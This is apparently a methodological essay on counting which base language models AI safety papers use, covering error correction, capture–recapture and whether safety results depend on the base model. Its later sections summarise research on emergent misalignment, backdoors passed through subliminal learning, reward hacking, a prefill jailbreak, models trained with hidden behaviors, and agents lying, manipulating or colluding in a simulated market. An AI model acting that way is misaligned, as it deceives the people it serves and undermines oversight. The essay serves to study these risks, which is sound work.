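### Correcting for a classifier's errors

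Suppose a classifier reads 1,000 sentences that cite language models and labels 250 of them (25%) as describing use. These counts are invented, but the error rates are those of Trišović's classifier, with a recall of 57.6% and a false-positive rate of 6.0%. The observed share mixes correct and false labels:

observed share = true share × recall + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate.

Solving for the true share gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), a paper on medical testing:

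true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate).

The estimated true share here is (0.25 − 0.06) / (0.576 − 0.06), or about 37%. As a check, if 368 of the 1,000 sentences describe use, the classifier finds 212 of them and wrongly adds 38 of the 632 background sentences, for a total of 250.

The correction can also lower a count. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that false positives and misses cancel when the true share equals the false-positive rate divided by the sum of the false-positive and miss rates. For Trišović's classifier, that is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.424), or about 12%. If 50% of the sentences citing a model describe use, the classifier labels 32% of them as use, but if only 2% do, it labels 7% as use. The raw count is therefore too low for a model that authors usually run when they cite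 it, and too high for one they mostly just discuss.

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) applied the correction to a security survey of "skills", which are add-ons for AI agents. In a hand-checked set of 200 skills, the survey's classifier missed 17.5% of the vulnerable ones and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the safe ones. The correction moved the estimated share of vulnerable skills only from 26.1% to 26.5%, because the true share happened to be close to the level at which missed skills and false alarms cancel out. A raw share can be nearly right even when the classifier makes many mistakes, but confirming this requires measuring its error rates.

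The margin of error depends on the hand-checked sample as well as on the number of sentences classified. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected share as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + π² r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r − f)².

Here p is the observed share, π the corrected share, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. The classifier labels n sentences, and people check m₀ background sentences and m₁ sentences that describe use. If they check 100 of each in the example, the 95% interval around 37% runs from about 26% to 47%. Running the classifier on a million sentences instead of 1,000 would narrow the margin only from 10 percentage points to 9, because most of the uncertainty comes from the hand-checked sample. Also checking 1,000 sentences of each kind by hand would reduce the margin to about 3 points.

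The false-positive rate matters most for a rarely used model. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which is about rare rule-breaking posts, recommends checking many negative examples because a small false-positive rate is hard to measure from a few.

### Why sentence error rates don't apply to papers

A census counts papers. Since one label is enough to make a paper a "user" of a model, the error rate for papers depends on how many sentences cite the model. If errors are independent, Trišović's rates for sentences give the following rates for papers:

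| How the paper cites the model | Chance that the classifier counts it as a user |
|---|---|
| Once, as background | 6% |
| Ten times, all as background | 46% |
| Once, describing use | 58% |
| Ten times, three of them describing use | 95% |

The last row is close to the average adopting paper in the study by Trišović and colleagues. Suppose every paper in a sample cites a model ten times, as in the second and fourth rows, and the classifier counts 60% of the papers as users. Correcting with the sentence rates gives a true share of 105%, which is impossible. Correcting with the paper rates of 95% and 46% gives 28%.

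*Catching One in Five* (2026), which studied an AI judge that looks for faults in the conversations of transaction agents, ran into a similar mismatch. It measured the judge's recall over types of fault, but the observed share over single turns of conversation. The paper therefore presents its corrected figures, three to six times the observed ones, only as an order of magnitude. In one batch the judge flagged nothing, and the correction couldn't be used. A count of zero is weak evidence of absence when recall is low. For example, if five papers used a grader and a search has a 20% chance of finding each one, there is a 33% chance that it finds none of them.

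Some corrected values are impossible. For a few small groups of papers, Trišović and colleagues estimated more false positives than there were papers labelled as users, and they reported growth rates for these groups instead of totals. Lee and colleagues cut their intervals off at 0 and 100%. This is reasonable when an estimate is slightly past the limit by chance, but a value like 105% may also mean that the error rates were measured on the wrong kind of unit, and cutting it off would hide that problem.

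The simplest solution is to measure the classifier's errors on whole papers. People read a random sample in full, record which models the researchers used, and compare their findings with the classifier's results. They should measure errors separately for each role, since models used as graders are easier to miss.

Sentences from the same paper also tend to share the same errors, so treating them as independent makes the margin of error too small. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compared reviews of scientific papers, therefore resampled whole papers. It drew 82 papers at random with replacement, drew new values for the classifier's error rates, applied the Rogan–Gladen correction, and repeated this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results gave the interval. A census of models could use the same procedure.

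### When the match itself is wrong

Many errors occur when a program identifies the wrong thing, and a yes-or-no correction doesn't fix these. In *Don't mention it*, Druskat, Chue Hong and colleagues (2024) hand-checked samples from two large collections of software mentions that programs had extracted from papers. In the first collection, 54% of the entries weren't mentions of software, and in the second, 23% weren't. The first collection has 558,792 entries, so perhaps 257,000 of them are real. This estimate excludes false entries but doesn't account for mentions the program missed.

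Only the other collection links mentions to the software itself. It had links for 20.5% of the sampled mentions, but 65.4% of those links led to the wrong software, so only about 7% of the mentions had a correct link. A program that matches model names in safety papers to Hugging Face pages could make the same kind of mistake, for example by matching "Llama 3" to a popular copy of the wrong size, so its matches need a separate check by hand.

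*Extracting Dataset Mentions in Forced Displacement and FCV Documents* (2026) weights precision above recall because false mentions would distort estimates of which datasets people use. The same weighting would work poorly for safety papers, because a search tuned to avoid false mentions tends to miss graders that are mentioned only once.

### Estimating what two searches both missed

Measuring recall requires some papers whose models are fully known. Without them, researchers can use the overlap between two searches to estimate how much is missing. Biologists call this method *capture–recapture* and use it to count animals. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) traces it to Petersen, who estimated the number of fish migrating into the Limfjord in 1896.

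In an invented example, a search of paper text finds 120 papers that used a Llama-based grader, a search of code finds 80, and 60 papers are in both results. The text search found 60 of the 80 papers in the code results, or 75%. If it also found 75% of all such papers, the total is 120 / 0.75 = 160. In general,

N = M × n / m,

where M and n are the numbers each search found and m is the overlap. The two searches together found 120 + 80 − 60 = 140 different papers, so they missed an estimated 20. A variant for small samples, Chapman's method, also gives about 160, with a 95% interval from 146 to 174.

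Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996), in *Use of the capture-recapture technique*, applied capture-recapture to a search for clinical trials in one diabetes journal. They searched once through the Medline database and once by hand. They estimated that there were 160 trials and that the two searches together had missed only two. The hand search missed articles through human error, while Medline missed articles with poor indexing or unclear abstracts. These causes are fairly unrelated, which suits the method.

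Searches of text and code are less likely to be independent, because the same authors write both. Suppose 200 papers really used a Llama-based grader, half by careful authors and half by careless ones. These numbers are also invented:

| Authors | Papers | Found in text | Found in code | Found in both | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 100 | 90 | 60 | 54 | 4 |
| Careless | 100 | 30 | 20 | 6 | 56 |
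| All | 200 | 120 | 80 | 60 | 60 |

The searches found the same totals as before, so the formula again gives 160, but this time they missed 60 papers instead of 20. The papers in the code results come mostly from careful authors, which makes the text search look more complete than it is. Applying the formula to each group separately gives the correct total of 100 for each. Researchers can't observe carefulness directly, but they could group papers by something related to it, such as whether the repository includes full instructions for repeating the experiment.

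The estimate can also be too high if authors leave details out of the paper because the code contains them, since this shrinks the overlap. A code search can never find papers without public code, so the estimate should cover only papers that have both text and code.

Two searches alone can't show whether they are independent. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources for this reason. It suggests that hospital records and disease registers overlap too much because the same doctors often report to both. For safety papers, replies from authors could be the third source, although authors who reply may also tend to document their work well.

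False entries can distort the estimate as much as dependence can. If the 20 papers found only in code had leftover settings for a grader that nobody ran, the correct code count would be 60, and all 60 papers would also appear in the text results. The estimate would fall from 160 to 120, which implies that the text search missed no papers. Researchers should therefore confirm each use before applying the formula. Webster and Kemp also found that the standard formulas often give totals that are too small. An estimate from text and code is best treated as a rough minimum unless there is evidence that authors put details in one place instead of the other.

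### When one model family is easier to find

Suppose researchers used two model families equally often, in 100 papers each, and a search finds 90% of the uses of family A and 60% of the uses of family B. The search finds 90 and 60 papers, so A appears to have 60% of the total and B 40%. These numbers are invented, but the effect follows from a general rule:

observed ratio of A to B = true ratio × (recall for A / recall for B).

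Dividing both counts by the average recall of 75% gives 120 and 80. This corrects the total to 200 but leaves the shares at 60% and 40%. The shares are corrected only when each count is divided by its own recall, which gives 100 and 100. Unequal recall can also reverse the ranking. If A's true share were 45% and B's 55%, A would still appear to lead with 55%.

Differences this large occur in software. *The Reciprocal Impact of Science and Software* (2026) describes earlier findings on lme4, a statistics package that authors cite through more than ten different items and in over 100 inconsistent forms. Counting only one item captures about half of the citations, and a dedicated index of software citations contained about 6% of one item's true total. A package with a single standard reference would look far more popular. Similarly, counts favor a language model family whose derivatives keep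 its name over one whose derivatives don't.

Using one set of error rates for every model family takes less hand-checking than measuring recall for each, but it can make comparisons between families wrong. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had AI judges mark exam answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology questions, one judge's recall minus its false-positive rate was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. This difference is the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen correction, so at 0.09 an error of one percentage point in the observed share becomes an error of about 11 points in the corrected share. In one comparison, sharing error rates between the two models gave a confident result in the wrong direction. In simulations where the judge's quality differed greatly between models, the shared correction was worse than no correction. A census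 should therefore publish uncorrected counts too, and correct a comparison between families only if it has checked enough papers from each.

### An audit of safety papers

An audit could combine these methods, starting with a *sampling frame*, the list of papers to sample from. This could be every paper that readers judge to be about AI safety from chosen conferences, workshops, preprint categories and company research pages over two years. The list shouldn't depend on which models the abstracts name.

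A random sample of 400 papers gives a margin of error of about 5 percentage points for a share near 50%. A sample that size is manageable. The Softcite collection, which covers almost 5,000 articles, took 36 paid student assistants two years, according to Druskat and colleagues. The sample would be about 8% as large, though searching each paper's code and appendices would add time.

Readers would fill in a separate line for each role a model played, recording the model's version, parent, base model, access route and the evidence for each. A second reader would repeat this for a random fifth of the papers, including those that looked easy. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) treats human labels as imperfect measurements and requires every item to have a known, nonzero chance of being checked. If the second reader saw only the difficult papers, the audit couldn't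 estimate the error rate for the rest.

The team would then trace each derivative to its base model through model pages and papers. Where the weights are public, it would run lineage tests on every derivative with no documented parent and on a random subsample of the documented ones. If the tests contradicted the records for 3 of 50 models sampled from 500, the estimate would be that about 6% of the documented lineages are wrong, with a 95% interval from roughly 1% to 17%. Lineage tests make errors too, so the team should investigate each contradiction before changing the record.

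For all 400 papers, the team would also write to the authors with specific questions, such as which model scored the answers and through which service. Asking only about incomplete papers would leave errors in apparently complete ones undetected. Some authors won't reply or won't remember, and any models still unidentified should stay "unknown".

The final result would be a range, with a lower bound that counts only confirmed uses and an upper bound that adds every paper that might contain one. *What Is Under the Hood?* (2026), a study of vulnerable dependencies in construction software, did part of this by recalculating its main result as if the repositories it couldn't assess were unaffected. It also modelled which of its 904 repositories it could assess, but didn't use that model to fill in missing results.

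The table shows how an audit might narrow the range for the share of papers that used at least one model descended from Llama. All the numbers are invented:

| Evidence used so far | Llama confirmed | Llama ruled out | Unknown | Possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 120 | 100 | 180 | 30–75% |
| Text and code | 150 | 130 | 120 | 38–68% |
| Plus parent tracing and lineage tests | 165 | 155 | 80 | 41–61% |
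| Plus author replies | 180 | 180 | 40 | 45–55% |

The team rules a paper out only after identifying every model in it well enough to exclude Llama, so one unnamed grader model can keep a paper in the "unknown" column. Sampling error widens the last range to about 40–60%.

Leaving out the 40 unknown papers would give an estimate of 50%, which is right only if those papers used Llama as often as the others. If the unknown models are mostly graders and filters, many of which descend from Llama, the true share is probably in the upper half of the range. Separate ranges for models under study and for graders would show how much of the uncertainty comes from each role.

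## Whether safety findings depend on the base model

Correcting an undercount matters only if the base model affects the results. A behavior might appear in Qwen models but not in Llama models, so a paper that tested only Qwen derivatives would not support a claim about language models in general. Models with the same base might also fail in the same ways, so ten derivatives of one base would provide less evidence than ten unrelated models. Alternatively, a result might appear in every model tested, or depend mainly on post-training.

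The ideal experiment would apply the same several kinds of post-training to each of several base models and compare the differences. Each study below does part of this.

### Emergent misalignment in different models

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code and found that the models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect they named *emergent misalignment*. Giordani (2025) recounts in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that the effect did not appear when the training code was secure or when the insecure code had an educational purpose. Turner and colleagues later produced the same effect by training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations.

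Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models of 4 to 671 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS families. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, which let them subtract the effect of fine-tuning in general. Each copy completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10.

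GPT-4o again became misaligned. The team trained each open-weight model twice with different random seeds, and only two models scored significantly below their secure-code copies both times. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 3.1 and 4.4 points lower, and Qwen3-235B scored 1.0 and 1.2 points lower. Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and Qwen3-30B-Base scored significantly lower in one of their two runs.

Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that size matters most, since the effect had a correlation of 0.67 with parameter count. That correlation depends on a few very large models. One is GPT-4o, whose size is an outside estimate. Two others, DeepSeek-V3.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, share a base model, so the 13 models provide fewer than 13 independent tests.

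Among the pairs that share a base model, DeepSeek-V3.1 lost 3.7 points on average and DeepSeek-V3.1-Base lost 1.8, so DeepSeek's post-training seems to have made the model more susceptible. With Qwen3-30B, the version without assistant training showed the effect once and the assistant version never did.

When the team used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 open-weight models became misaligned. This finding is more general but less surprising, because many of the 240 sentences concern harm and human safety, which overlap with medical advice. The test therefore partly measured what the models had learned directly.

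Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tried to exclude that overlap. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets with the same settings, and dropped test questions from the same field as the training data. They measured eight kinds of misbehavior, and expressed each change as a share of the room left for the model to get worse:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

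If a model's rate of deceptive answers rises from 60% to 80%, Δ is 0.5. A rise from 10% to 30% gives only 0.22.

| Model | Average Δ, all behaviors | Δ for deception |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 |
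| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 |

The models clearly differ in susceptibility, but the differences don't follow model family. Qwen3-8B is closer to Gemma-3-12B than to Qwen3-32B, and the Qwen models range from moderately susceptible to unaffected. Size doesn't explain the order either. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an experiment by Chua and colleagues in which medical data made Qwen3-32B misaligned about 42% of the time and Qwen3-8B at most 9%. Here, the smaller model was slightly more susceptible. The two results may differ because the teams used different data and settings.

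Ministral-3-14B also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect damage to the model. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual architecture, and the adapters reached the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers. Its score may show only that this kind of fine-tuning had little effect on it, not that its base model is safe. Domingues and colleagues also trained each combination only once, and Schreiber and Goldstein's results show how much scores can change on a second run.

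Each base model appears only once in the table, with its developer's own post-training, so the study can't separate the influence of the base model from that of the post-training.

The choice of questions can matter as much as the choice of model. Betley and colleagues' best-known figures come from eight questions they selected for showing interesting behavior. Schreiber and Goldstein note that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on those questions but only 6% of the time on a larger set chosen in advance. When Domingues and colleagues put the same eight questions to their models after fine-tuning on insecure code, the average misalignment rate was 0.00, but discrimination had risen by 0.18 on their own scale. A team using only the eight questions would have reported no effect in any of these models.

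### A pattern that held in every model

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, looked for a rule that predicts which questions will bring out the bad behavior. They ran 822 test prompts through each model before fine-tuning and recorded its internal activations. They then measured how far each prompt's activations were from the average for the prompts in the harmful training data. After fine-tuning, the models gave the most harmful answers to the closest prompts. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning, and was strongly negative in all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

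The figure of −0.73 somewhat overstates the strength of the pattern, because the team averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported each model's best layer. But they show that the pattern appears in many other layers, so the choice of layer didn't create it.

The 12 combinations cover six models, of which four are Qwen, one is Gemma and one is OLMo. Two of the Qwen models, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, descend from Qwen2.5-32B, so the rule has held for five base models from three developers. This is good support for a general pattern, though slightly less than readers might infer from the paper's list of six models.

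The same study found that changing the format of the training data, by rewriting medical advice as computer code or insecure code as advice, reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5% in the models tested. If two papers used different models and got different results, the difference could therefore come from the data.

### Subliminal learning and shared weights

The base model matters most clearly in *subliminal learning*, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's seemingly unrelated outputs. Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher a preference for a particular animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the animal and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student came to prefer the same animal if it shared the teacher's base model, but not if the two had started from different weights.

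They also gave a mathematical reason, which is easiest to see in a simplified form. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and the teacher then moves by a small amount d. For any input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about Jd, where J is the matrix that describes how the output changes with the weights. If the student takes one training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by ηJᵀJd. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's is

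d · ηJᵀJd = η|Jd|²,

which can't be negative. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. If the student starts from different weights, the difference between their outputs is no longer Jd, and the argument doesn't apply.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that Schrodi and colleagues later traced most of the signal to rare positions in the text where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. Removing those positions from training mostly stopped the transfer.

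*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether preferences for cats, dogs and tigers transfer between Qwen and OLMo models, in both directions. The students named the animal about as often as before training, or less often. The largest increase was for dogs, from 11.9% to 13.2% in the OLMo student. With six comparisons, a difference that large would appear by chance about a quarter of the time.

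However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that a shared base model isn't strictly necessary. The study used small Pythia and OLMo models, which let the researchers vary the starting weights, the pretraining data and the data order separately. They trained thousands of students on number sequences and compared each with control students whose numbers came from a teacher without the preference. The table gives the share of students that favored the animal more than every control did, and the median increase among those students.

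| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and data | 37% | 2.5 |
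| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer was above chance in every row. But for Pythia, the typical increase was over 40 times larger with the same model than with a model that had different starting weights and data order. The models in the second row were pretrained separately and count as different base models, but sharing only their random starting weights still made transfer stronger.

While preparing this experiment, Tang and colleagues discovered that some published Pythia models shared starting weights that were supposed to be different. They had to train replacements. A researcher who trusted the documentation would have mistaken transfer between models with the same starting weights for transfer between unrelated models.

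In a second set of experiments, the student wrote ordinary text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. In 13 pairs, a teacher made from the other model was better than one made from the student's own base.

This kind of transfer is easier to explain, because the student's training signal includes the probability the teacher assigns to the word "bear". When the team removed animal names from that signal in one test, almost nothing transferred from the smaller Pythia model to a larger one, though some transfer remained between copies of the same model. Most of these experiments used models with only 160 million parameters, so the numbers may be quite different for the models safety researchers usually study.

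Subliminal learning can pass on more than a liking for an animal. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after it trained on unrelated data from a teacher with that skill. The researchers also transferred backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that appear only in response to a particular cue. A derivative could therefore acquire a weakness from its teacher as well as from its parent, and the risk is probably greatest when all three share a base model.

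### Random rewards and Qwen's mathematics scores

Reinforcement learning for mathematics usually has a model write several answers to a question and rewards the correct ones. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) assigned rewards at random instead. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, before this training. Its score rose by 29.1 percentage points with rewards for correct answers and by 21.4 points with random rewards. Rewarding only wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points.

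The same rewards helped the other Qwen2.5 models to varying degrees, but they almost never helped Llama and OLMo models and sometimes made them worse. Many papers had proposed new training methods after testing them only on Qwen. When the team tried two of these methods on other models, the gains mostly disappeared.

The ten models in the experiment come from only about four base models. Llama-3.2-3B inherited weights from Llama-3.1-8B, so all four Llama models share one base, and the two OLMo models share another. The four Qwen models have two bases if Alibaba made the smaller mathematical model the same way as the larger one. The claim that random rewards don't work outside Qwen was therefore first based on evidence from two base models.

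The team's first explanation was a habit of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which often writes Python code while solving a problem, even though it can't run the code. It answered correctly 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% when it didn't. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%. A 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* adds that clipping, a limit on the size of each training update, favors answers the model was already likely to give.

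Judging by the published figures, the shift to code seems to explain only part of the gain. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, using code for 90% of the answers would have raised the score to about 58%, and using it for all of them would have raised it to 60.9%. The actual score was about 71%, so accuracy must also have improved on answers with code, answers without it, or both.

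### The contamination explanation and the replies

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, proposed that Qwen's training data had included the test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem exactly in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a test published after Qwen2.5, both rates were zero. The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized. Training with correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance on these problems, but training with random rewards gave no reliable gain.

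Their results also show that the base model doesn't fully determine how much of the test a model can recite. Qwen2.5-7B, the base of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, completed only 21.2% of the problems exactly, far fewer than the math model did. Alibaba's extra mathematical training may have added memorized problems or made existing memories easier to bring out.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for the memorized answers inside the model. They copied activations from the Qwen model trained with spurious rewards into the original, one layer at a time, and the results pointed to layers 18 to 20 as the source of the correct answers. By strengthening or weakening certain units there, they could raise or lower the model's score on the contaminated tests. They found no comparable mechanism in Llama or OLMo, but Qwen3-8B showed the same signs of contamination as Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

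Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, disagreed with both explanations. Random rewards still helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B with clipping turned off, so clipping can't be the cause. Random rewards also raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, before the training became unstable. Its base model, Llama-3.1-8B, had got worse in the earlier experiment, so later training reversed a result that had seemed to depend on the base model.

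Chen and colleagues argue that what matters is how strong a model already is. If n of a model's G answers to a question are correct, random rewards cost the correct answers an expected

n(G − n)/G

of the credit they should receive. With 16 answers, the loss is 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But the loss is also 1.75 when only 2 are correct, so the formula alone doesn't explain why weak models fail to improve. Chen and colleagues add a further argument that strong models lose less by having wrong answers rewarded.

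Their evidence against contamination also has gaps. They acknowledge that the distilled Llama model's base and teacher both show contamination on MATH-500. They count QwQ-32B, which also improved, as a separate family from Qwen-Math, though Alibaba's Qwen team made both.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoided the contamination problem by using newly generated problems and OLMo 2, whose developers publish many intermediate checkpoints. The study compared a checkpoint from the end of pretraining with one from 5 billion tokens into midtraining. Both learned from the same answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each. When the answers came from the later checkpoint, the earlier one gained 2.9 percentage points on average and the later one gained 13.7.

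This shows that random rewards can work on a non-Qwen model without leaked test problems, and that a little midtraining can change the outcome. Some of the most striking results are less reliable. When the answers came from the earlier checkpoint, the later one rose from 13.5% to 80.0% in its best run, but its average gain was only 4.5 points, nearly all of it from that run.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, settings and models. Several causes probably contribute. Contamination explains much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, but the new OLMo results show that it can't explain every case. Whatever the causes, a training method tested only on Qwen2.5-Math may not work on other models.

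The review also mentions a difference in *reward hacking*, which bears more directly on safety. Reward hacking means earning rewards through a flaw in the scoring. Llama-3.1-8B resisted it even after researchers had primed the model to exploit such flaws, while Qwen models of similar size did not.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Models can also share weaknesses without any special training. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Llama-3.2-90B-Vision and Llama-3.1-70B agreed 97% of the time, which makes sense because Meta built the first on the language model of the second.

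When Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although neither company has announced a connection between the models. Agreement on answers can't prove common ancestry, but if two models agreed more often than a known parent and its derivative, that would be a good reason to run a proper lineage test.

Across a larger group of models, Kim and colleagues found more agreement between models with the same developer, the same architecture or similar sizes. They also found that accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different developers. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues likewise found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Their measure corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone.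 A safety team that checks one strong model with another may therefore miss some failures even if the two have different base models.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made when forecasting 568 events. The models may well share biases, but these correlations can't show how much. The study defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0 and is the same for every model, so even unrelated forecasts can have strongly correlated errors. For example, if half the events happen and two forecasters choose their probabilities independently at random, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, their errors will have a correlation of 0.8.

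### Jailbreaks and the effect of post-training

The broadest comparison of safety across models is *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026). It covers 32 open-weight models of 3 to 235 billion parameters, from 13 families. The team used five sets of harmful requests and 56 jailbreak techniques and measured the *attack success rate*, the share of requests that led to an unsafe response.

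Safety differed greatly between model families. GPT-OSS, Qwen3-Next and Gemma 3 were the safest, and DeepSeek's distilled R1 models, Mistral v0.3 and Seed-OSS were the most vulnerable. Li, Zhen and colleagues conclude that a model's reasoning ability and training matter more for safety than its size or architecture.

The study also includes the Qwen2.5 and Llama models that DeepSeek used to make the distilled R1 models, so its results don't simply rank base models. The distilled versions were consistently less safe than the models they came from. A developer can therefore make a model much less safe without changing its base, and anyone who judged a Llama derivative by the record of Meta's own assistant could be badly wrong.

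Safety also changes within a model family over time. Ministral-3-14B, from December 2025, had an attack success rate 40.2% lower than that of the older Mistral-7B v0.3. The newer model is larger and has different pretraining and newer post-training, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences made it safer.

Many model families shared one weakness. If attackers can write the first words of a model's answer, they can make the model appear to have already agreed to a harmful request. Versions of this attack raised the success rate by 35 to 41 percentage points on average, and for Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct it rose from 0.6% to 96.5%. For a test like this one, the choice of base model matters less than whether a service lets users write the start of an answer.

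One study that ranked several Qwen models used a Qwen3 model to write the attack prompts and Qwen3Guard to judge the responses. Because some graders are known to favor models related to them, someone should repeat the ranking with another grader before relying on small differences.

*aiXamine* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about post-training by comparing Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B with derivatives made by different distillation methods. Models with the same base often differed more in safety and usefulness than models from different developers. Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 changed the models' internal representations almost completely, while another method, IDA, left them close to the original. This supports the view that the base model doesn't determine how safely a derivative behaves. But both studies rely heavily on DeepSeek's distilled models, and lighter fine-tuning may preserve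 more of the base model's behavior.

Results from API models are harder to interpret. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) placed models in a simulated market and counted emails that contained lies, manipulation or proposals to collude. The rates for individual models ranged from 3.5% to 38.1%. They varied more between versions from the same developer (an average standard deviation of 10.0 percentage points) than between the developers' averages (a standard deviation of 2.2 points).

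The comparison understates the developer's influence, because averaging several versions removes much of their variation. Some models also sent as few as 21 emails, so their rates are rough estimates. Still, knowing only that a model came from OpenAI or Anthropic would not have been enough to predict its behavior well. It is impossible to tell whether knowing its base model would have helped more, because the developers have not disclosed which versions share one.

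## What an undercount does to a safety conclusion

When a finding depends on the base model, people who miscount base models can draw the wrong conclusion. They may count derivatives as separate models, which makes the evidence look more diverse than it is. They may miss uses of a base model, so a flaw in it seems to affect fewer papers than it does. Or they may credit a result to a model that didn't produce it.

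### Three errors

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviors, such as a secret preference for Russia's interests, to compare tools that help an AI investigator find such behaviors. They made the models by combining 14 behaviors with four training recipes, and they describe them as "highly diverse". The recipes mattered a lot. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. But all the main results come from copies of one base model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

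The team acknowledges this and also released versions built on Qwen 3 14B, but did not report audits of them. The best tool raised the investigator's success rate from 35.5% to 58.0%. A reader who treats 56 as the sample size will be too confident that the tool would help as much with a model that isn't a Llama.

Missed uses also make it harder to tell which papers are affected by a flaw in a model. *AuditBench* used Claude Haiku 4.5 as its investigator, and Schreiber and Goldstein used it to score answers in their study of emergent misalignment. They had GPT-4.1-mini score 100 of the same answers, and the two models' scores agreed only moderately (0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). If someone discovered that Claude Haiku 4.5 overlooks a certain kind of deception, both papers would need rechecking, but a list of the models they studied wouldn't include it. Both papers at least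 name the model. A paper that reports using "the HarmBench classifier", without saying that it is based on Llama 2, would be harder to find if someone discovered a flaw in Llama 2.

The clearest cases of results credited to the wrong model involve unofficial resellers. In the audit by Zhang and colleagues, harmfulness scores from resellers were sometimes higher than the official API's and sometimes lower, so adding or subtracting a constant would not correct the affected papers' results.

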